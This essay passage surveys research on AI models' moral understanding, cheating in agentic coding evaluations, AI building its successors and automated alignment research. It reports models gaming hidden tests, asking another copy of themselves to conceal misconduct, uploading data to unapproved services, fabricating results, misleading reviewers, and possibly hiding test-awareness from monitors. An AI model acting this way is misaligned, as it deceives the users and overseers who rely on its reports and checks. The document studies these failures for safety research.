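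A second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, found the same biases in the models, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third study, which used everyday conflicts from an internet forum, such as whether to help a roommate, also found these biases. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that merely replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted them.

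If a model's recommendation depends on the label, the model can't be a reliable guide to what people would want on reflection. It may still have the relevant knowledge, just as a person who knows a subject well can give careless answers to an oddly worded test. But developers who want to use a model to score another system's plans need it to give the right answers, not just to have the knowledge.

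### Rules, summaries and meanings

A few tests come closer to testing whether models understand intended meaning. MoralExceptQA is a set of cases in which somebody might reasonably break a rule. An AI needs to judge such exceptions to interpret the traffic minister's order to keep every car to the right. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models predict people's judgements of these cases better if they write out their reasoning first. A wrong answer given without written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

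Summarising a text also requires some grasp of what its author meant. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson et al. (2026) examined how a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received very little training beyond predicting text, summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminism as dating advice based on gender stereotypes. It did better with United Nations documents, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording.

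The experiment can't show whether GPT-3 misunderstood these texts or understood them but failed to do what the researchers wanted. Much of its training text about gun laws presumably came from Americans arguing about them, and nobody had trained it to report an author's view faithfully.

Models newer than GPT-3 also show the cultural skew. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) cites two studies, with tens of thousands of human participants, which found that GPT models answer questions about values more like people in Western countries than like people elsewhere. Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from American models, but this paper examines Chinese models and concludes that American values persist in them too. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compares models with two large international surveys and reports a correlation of about 0.61 for non-Western regions. Dillion and colleagues found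 a correlation of 0.95 in 2023, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that the same model judges dilemmas differently in different languages, and that its judgements match the values of each language's speakers inconsistently. This counts against the idea that a model adopts the values of, say, Hindi speakers when someone addresses it in Hindi. It also creates a problem for attempts to define an AI's goal by its concept of "what people want", since that concept may depend on who is asking and in what language.

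### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for moral concepts without asking the model anything. While a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ. A simple test for whether these numbers contain information about, say, fairness is to multiply each of them by a weight and see whether the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ > *t*

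The researchers choose the weights using sentences they have already labelled, then test the formula on new ones. If it works, the information was in the network in an easily accessible form. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method to recover psychologists' categories of moral concern, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, particularly from a network's middle layers. The paper takes such results to suggest that a network can acquire moral concepts from ordinary text, without explicit moral instruction.

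This fits Wentworth's suspicion that a system learns some human concepts just by learning to predict the world. But the formula may pick out information that the network does not use when it generates text.

### Stated values and chosen actions

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares models' knowledge of people with the models' own choices. The researchers wrote short scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, varying how serious the crime was and whether the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. For each scenario, they asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

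When the models were asked what is right, each one's median rate of recommending a report was above 0.9. The rates were much lower when they were asked what people do, and fell as the relationship became closer. For a burglary by a best friend, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting it is right but that people wouldn't do it, because of loyalty. When the models were asked for their own decision, their answers mostly matched the ones they gave about what is right.

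The paper treats this as a possible source of serious misalignment, since the model's decisions don't reflect the social sensitivity shown in its predictions. But it might equally be what developers want. An honest accountant would report a friend's fraud even though he knows that many people would protect the friend. The experiment shows that a model can predict one course of conduct and choose another, but the model's "decision" was only an answer to a question about a best friend it doesn't have.

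Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether the actions a model selects match the values it states. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 settings. They then paired each setting with 56 values from a standard psychological list, which gave 7,392 cases. For each case, they used an AI model to write one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 actions in total. In separate tasks, seven models then stated how far they agreed with each value in each setting and chose between the two actions.

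The two answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues call the gap alarming, partly because they use a stricter measure that leaves out the cases where a model endorses a value both times:

F1 = 2*R* / (2*R* + *M*)

Here *R* is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value both times and *M* is the number of conflicts. GPT-3.5-turbo had 1,421 conflicts, and its answers matched in 81 per cent of all cases. If it had rejected the value both times in 150 cases, its score would still be only 300/1,721, or about 0.17. Its actual average was about 0.18.

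Chance would produce more conflict than this. If a model endorsed values three quarters of the time in each task, with no connection between its answers, they would conflict 37.5 per cent of the time. The models' stated values were therefore some guide to their choices, but not a reliable one.

Some of the conflicts can also be read more charitably. One model endorsed loyalty in American religious life but chose to criticise fellow believers publicly when it disagreed with them, rather than always supporting them. Another rejected "social power" at work in India but chose to delegate tasks and hold a team to its deadlines, as a good manager would. Shen and colleagues asked people from the relevant cultures to check 90 of the actions, which scored 0.88 for correctness, so badly written actions might account for part of the gap. One of the researchers checked about 7,100 conflicts for potential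 risks and recorded 480, most often discrimination.

The models erred in different directions. GPT-3.5-turbo usually rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, while Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. A single hidden aim shared by all the models would not easily explain this difference. The experiment also provides little evidence of what the models would do with real tools, because they chose between written descriptions rather than carrying out actions.

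### Cheating on programming tasks

Stronger evidence comes from models that work as agents, writing and running code over many steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) had trouble making this estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model kept cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the problem. On one task GPT-5.6 Sol got information about the hidden tests used to grade its work, and on another it obtained hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup.

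The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated length of task | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. The tasks it discards in the middle row because the model cheated on them include some of the most informative ones.

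Cheating alone doesn't show that a model knows what people want and ignores it, because the model may not have noticed that a shortcut was forbidden. Stronger evidence comes from cases OpenAI reported to METR, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. That is hard to explain unless the model represented, in some form, that people would object. METR also saw the model reason a good deal about its evaluation environment.

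OpenAI reported related problems outside the tests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the company took real coding tasks from its own employees and counted how often the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and making up research results. This happened in about one task in 400 (0.251%), which OpenAI called low in absolute terms, but the rate was well above that of the previous model, GPT-5.5.

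One in 400 is a low rate for a single task but adds up over many. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.00251)ⁿ

This passes one half at 276 tasks, which a team giving the model 50 tasks a day would reach in less than a week. Whether this matters depends on what the model can do before somebody notices, so OpenAI advised users to supervise it during long tasks.

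METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about it. METR writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a model that knows better might cheat

Nobody has established why GPT-5.6 Sol behaves this way. The main explanations differ in what they imply about how to stop it.

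| Explanation | What should reduce the misconduct |
|---|---|
| The model pays too little attention to context | Stating clearly what it may not do |
| The test is artificial | Giving it realistic work |
| Training rewarded the wrong thing | Better scoring during training |
| The model has a goal that conflicts with the user's | Changing the goal; rules and monitoring might only teach it to be careful |

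OpenAI's explanation comes closest to inattention. Transformer reports that the company blames overeagerness and a tendency to interpret instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes it may do whatever nobody has forbidden. METR gives this some support, since it believes the wording of the task and the surrounding prompt can affect how often a model cheats. But METR's definition of cheating includes strategies that the task disallows, and in a set of simple test scenarios, OpenAI's earlier model o3 often cheated even after researchers had told it not to. Inattention does not explain well why a model would break an explicit rule, and it explains even less well why a model would hide the evidence.

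Artificial settings probably account for some of the cheating. A programming test with a hidden answer resembles a puzzle, and a model may treat finding the answer as part of the game, much as people do things in computer games that they wouldn't do at work. This would explain why misconduct seems much rarer in the tasks from OpenAI's employees than in METR's tests, although the two counted different things. But one serious incident in 400 ordinary tasks is more than this explanation predicts.

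Faulty rewards could explain why models cheat. Developers train models to program largely by rewarding whatever passes a software check. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30 per cent of the time and a cheating attempt 80 per cent. If the developers catch a fraction *d* of the cheats and give them no reward, cheating earns 0.8 × (1 − *d*) on average, which exceeds the 0.3 from honest work unless they catch at least 62.5 per cent of the cheats. Experiments support this explanation. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length substantially increases how often it exploits loopholes in its instructions, and countermeasures applied only when the model is in use reduce the exploits without ending them.

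Rewarding the wrong thing is one way to give a model a conflicting goal. A model that cheats might have learned a general aim of getting high scores, or it might have learned a collection of tricks that it uses wherever they fit. A general aim is more worrying, because the model could find new ways to pursue it in situations that its training never covered. The attempts at concealment are some evidence of a general aim, but a few incidents can't settle the question, and a model could also imitate concealment from stories about people who get caught.

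METR finds the clumsiness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch a systematic attempt to gain power. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, found that it mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it might be in a test. This makes METR's argument less reassuring. As Transformer explains, the model may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them and not mention it.

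Under each of these explanations, the model could still know what people want. A model that reads its instructions too permissively might still answer correctly if someone asked whether the user would mind. The evidence therefore counts against the claim that an AI will follow the intended meaning of its instructions if it knows that meaning. It is less relevant to the weaker claim that the AI's makers can easily get it to do so, since every row of the table except the last suggests a fairly ordinary fix.

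### What further training changes

Training on approved conduct usually makes models more likely to do what people mean. A network that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its data. Chatbots answer the question because developers train them further. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.6 Sol did nothing a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 399 of every 400 coding tasks. Newer models can also be better at following instructions that earlier models might have overridden. When researchers told GPT-4 to decide moral dilemmas by duty rather than consequences, it essentially ignored the instruction, whereas o3-mini followed it. These models differ in many ways, so training on conduct may not fully explain the difference.

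The last of Cheung, Maier and Lieder's four studies better isolates the effect of later training by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, another had received the usual training for a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, had learned from about 10 million human responses in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed a strong bias towards inaction and answering "no". Maier told Dolan that the bias came from efforts to make the model behave as its developers and users thought a good chatbot should.

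All three versions started with the same general knowledge of people, so their answers differed because of what developers did afterwards. The same is true of the model that began to express a desire to harm people after researchers trained it on insecure code. It could not have learned from the code that people would welcome harm. Later training can move a model's conduct closer to or further from what people want, while its knowledge of what they want stays much the same.

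This later training is alignment work, and developers work hard at choosing the examples, writing the scoring rules and looking for what went wrong. Without that work, they would have a model like the GPT-3 of 2021, which contained a lot of information about Merkel but still misrepresented her.

The effects of further training may be harder to judge as models improve. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, they discourage cheating in general, but they also favour the kinds they miss. OpenAI tries to limit this by not penalising the private reasoning a model writes before it acts, so the model has less pressure to hide its intentions there. METR could become more concerned about future models if they misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether a model misbehaves less or just hides it better, outsiders would need deep access to a company's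 internal systems, which evaluations before release don't normally give them.

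## AI systems that help build their successors

Language models now write much of the code that companies use to build the next language models. This is the closest thing yet to a seed AI, although it differs from Yudkowsky's scenario in most respects. The cheating that METR and OpenAI found is also more serious now, because a model that cheats may be working on its own successor.

### Which features of the seed AI exist now

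Yudkowsky's seed AI starts as a modest program that people write by hand. People still write the program that trains a language model, with more and more help from existing models, but they don't write the network it produces.

The seed then rewrites its own code. The nearest modern figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But changing the company's software doesn't change the weights in Claude's own network. Improvements go into a new model, which Anthropic has to train. The work is also spread across many agents. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, as of August, about 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This process resembles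 Good's machine that designs its own replacement more than a program that edits itself.

The engineer's cautious assumption of 2001 was that self-improvement would need no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates its research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which the company calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area. People are still so involved that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for them, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

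People also still choose the goals of the research, though Anthropic has some evidence that Claude is getting better at this kind of judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments when a colleague had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and had models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

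Human supervision can also become very limited. One automated monitor at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

Developers write functions to score particular tasks, though not to specify a model's final goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. This kind of work is easy to automate because people can define success in advance. Developers have no comparable function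 for scoring whether a model's values are good.

The last feature, little contact with human culture, is the furthest from current practice, since these models learn from human writing. That contact could still shrink if developers fill the later stages of training with text from other models.

### How fast the loop runs

Anthropic's figures come from measuring its own work. The company says the eightfold increase in code per engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the September index on internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate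 AI-generated work carries risks.

METR, an outside evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. It estimated that since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without it the rate would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

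The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speedup could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to redact, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

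Progress can accelerate without sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems could keep it going even when the number of researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the pace of further discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The acceleration sustains itself if

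*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency directly changes the pace of discovery. The same gain raises AI capabilities by *b* per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the pace by *c* per cent, so the total effect is *a* + *bc*. If *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the total is 0.8, so doubling efficiency less than doubles the pace of discovery, and percentage growth slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.5, the total is 1.05 and percentage growth speeds up. The threshold of one plays the same role as it did for Yudkowsky's *k*.

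Using the data available in September, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual gain had been around 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15 per cent gain to four times. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to be too high, but the gain per point has also been increasing. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

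thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR itself saw no evidence of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but it told readers that it had no confidence in that conclusion. An extrapolation also has to assume that AI will take over choosing research directions as readily as it took over writing code.

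Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop might improve only narrow capabilities. An AI could get much better at making training more efficient without improving as much at other valuable work. Successive models could then become better AI engineers while their understanding of people improved only slowly.

### What one generation passes to the next

Language models acquire many human concepts early, which changes the problem of timing when one of them helps to build a successor. The more pressing question is then whether the successor will also have the intended goals.

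A seed AI that edits itself would tend to keep its goals, but a company's newly trained network does not automatically inherit its predecessor's. The new network acquires its dispositions from its own training, so the old model's faults and virtues may not carry over. Developers therefore have a new chance to shape those dispositions with each generation, as long as they control the training.

Values can pass from one model to the next when the old model writes training data. If it writes thousands of examples of good conduct, the new model learns whatever habits the examples share, including ones nobody asked for. The old model may also grade the new one's answers. If it scores reassuring medical advice slightly higher than accurate advice, the new model may learn to reassure, even if it understands the difference better than the grader does. If the old model also helps design the training,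 it influences which faults people look for.

Whether small faults grow depends on how much of each fault the next model inherits. Suppose a model does something its users would strongly object to in 0.25 per cent of tasks, about the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each successor has *r* times its predecessor's rate, plus 0.05 percentage points of new misconduct:

next rate = *r* × current rate + 0.05

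| *r* | What happens to inherited misconduct | Rate after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Developers remove half of it each time | 0.10% |
| 1 | All of it passes on | 0.75% |
| 1.5 | It grows by half each time | 20% |

All the figures except the starting rate are invented, and nobody knows the real value of *r*. Anthropic takes the last row seriously, writing that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". It also considers the opposite possibility, that well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed. Developers can reduce *r* only for misconduct they can detect. If they halve the visible misconduct in each generation while the hidden misconduct grows by half, their measurements will show only the improvement.

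Experiments have shown that models can pass traits to each other through training data without a reader of the data noticing. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on the lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. In a similar experiment they passed on a tendency to give harmful answers, even though they had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had started from different networks. So checking the text for bad content isn't enough when the old and new models share a starting point, but training the successor from a fresh network should reduce this kind of transfer.

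All of this could happen without a model trying to pass on its goals. A model that did try could favour its own habits when grading answers, or leave a test out of the training plan. GPT-5.6 Sol has in some cases asked another copy of itself to conceal misconduct, so models may not always report on each other honestly.

### Letting AI do the alignment work

If AI systems can speed up capabilities research, they might also speed up alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten common failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, they gave five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a small open model that was prone to it. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, saw the scores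 and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. They combined the benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

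On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better on almost every comparison in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model with simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behavior. This is good evidence that the agents changed how the models behaved and didn't merely prepare them for particular tests.

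For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. That advantage less easily explains why agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

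A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer who had to approve its plan (some attempts fell into more than one group). Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, made the final judgement on each suspicious case.

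In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align a model slightly more capable than itself, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could write training data but not invent new training methods. It had to address all ten failures together, because fixing one can worsen another. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of around 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

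The result is striking for so little data, but Sonnet 5 spent those 60 hours trying to raise its score on the same audit, so the score probably overstates how well its solution works. The early version had also already received some training with alignment-relevant data. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, where faulty rewards can encourage cheating. The agents also can't fix a failure that nobody has built a test for.

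People had also done an important part of the job before the agents started, by deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy when they chose and checked the benchmarks. The agents' task was closer to value loading than to value identification. It was still alignment work, even though an AI did most of it, so its success doesn't show that capable systems become safe without such work.

### Does the helper have to be trustworthy already?

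Critics of this plan say it is circular. We want the AI's help because we don't know how to make an AI trustworthy, but we can't rely on its help unless it is trustworthy. An untrustworthy helper could hide a flaw in the next model's training. The problem resembles the earlier objection that a superintelligence can't advise on the code it grows from, because it doesn't exist until after that code is written. Here an adviser exists in time, but we don't know whether to believe it.

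The usual reply is that the helper can be modest and people can check its work, just as a student can verify a long proof line by line without trusting the mathematician who wrote it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator. The operating system blocked the agents' access to the hidden benchmark, so people had to trust the test much more than they had to trust the agents.

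This reply works for problems whose answers are easy to score. Anthropic had another team of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people still had to check whether it worked in practice.

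*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the full plan, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The first agent must not be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. It provides evidence that the second agent isn't scheming either, the second does the same for the third, and so on. If the steps are small enough, each agent may be able to do the research that its successor requires. The plan avoids circularity at the start if people can establish without AI help that the first agent is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think misconduct in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive.

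Their main objection applies even if every agent is honest. Someone has to decide what test results imply about a system that nobody can safely try out in dangerous situations. People are often bad at this judgement, and there is no answer key to check it against. Training an agent on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. A careless agent might also reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py".

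Mistakes can also be hard to see in the combined results of studies that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies each have a one in five chance of missing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten assume that a model's conduct comes from its learned persona, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this assumption is wrong in a way that makes every study fail, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in ten. Agents that share a network and training data are likely to share such assumptions, and having them write more studies would not reduce this risk.

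In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake, but here the first clear evidence might come from a dangerous system already in use. Chen and colleagues suggest that alignment research may also fall behind because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each fix takes much longer to test than a change that makes a program run faster. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research on safety. Within AI-driven research, the share was about 12 per cent. The company cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of its safety work.

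Whether a modest helper is enough therefore depends on how much of the work people can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with questions that experts can judge reliably but novices can't. Researchers could give novices an AI assistant and a method for reviewing its work, then compare their conclusions with the experts'. If the novices accepted the assistant's errors, people supervising a more capable AI would probably accept its errors too, with no experts available to correct them.
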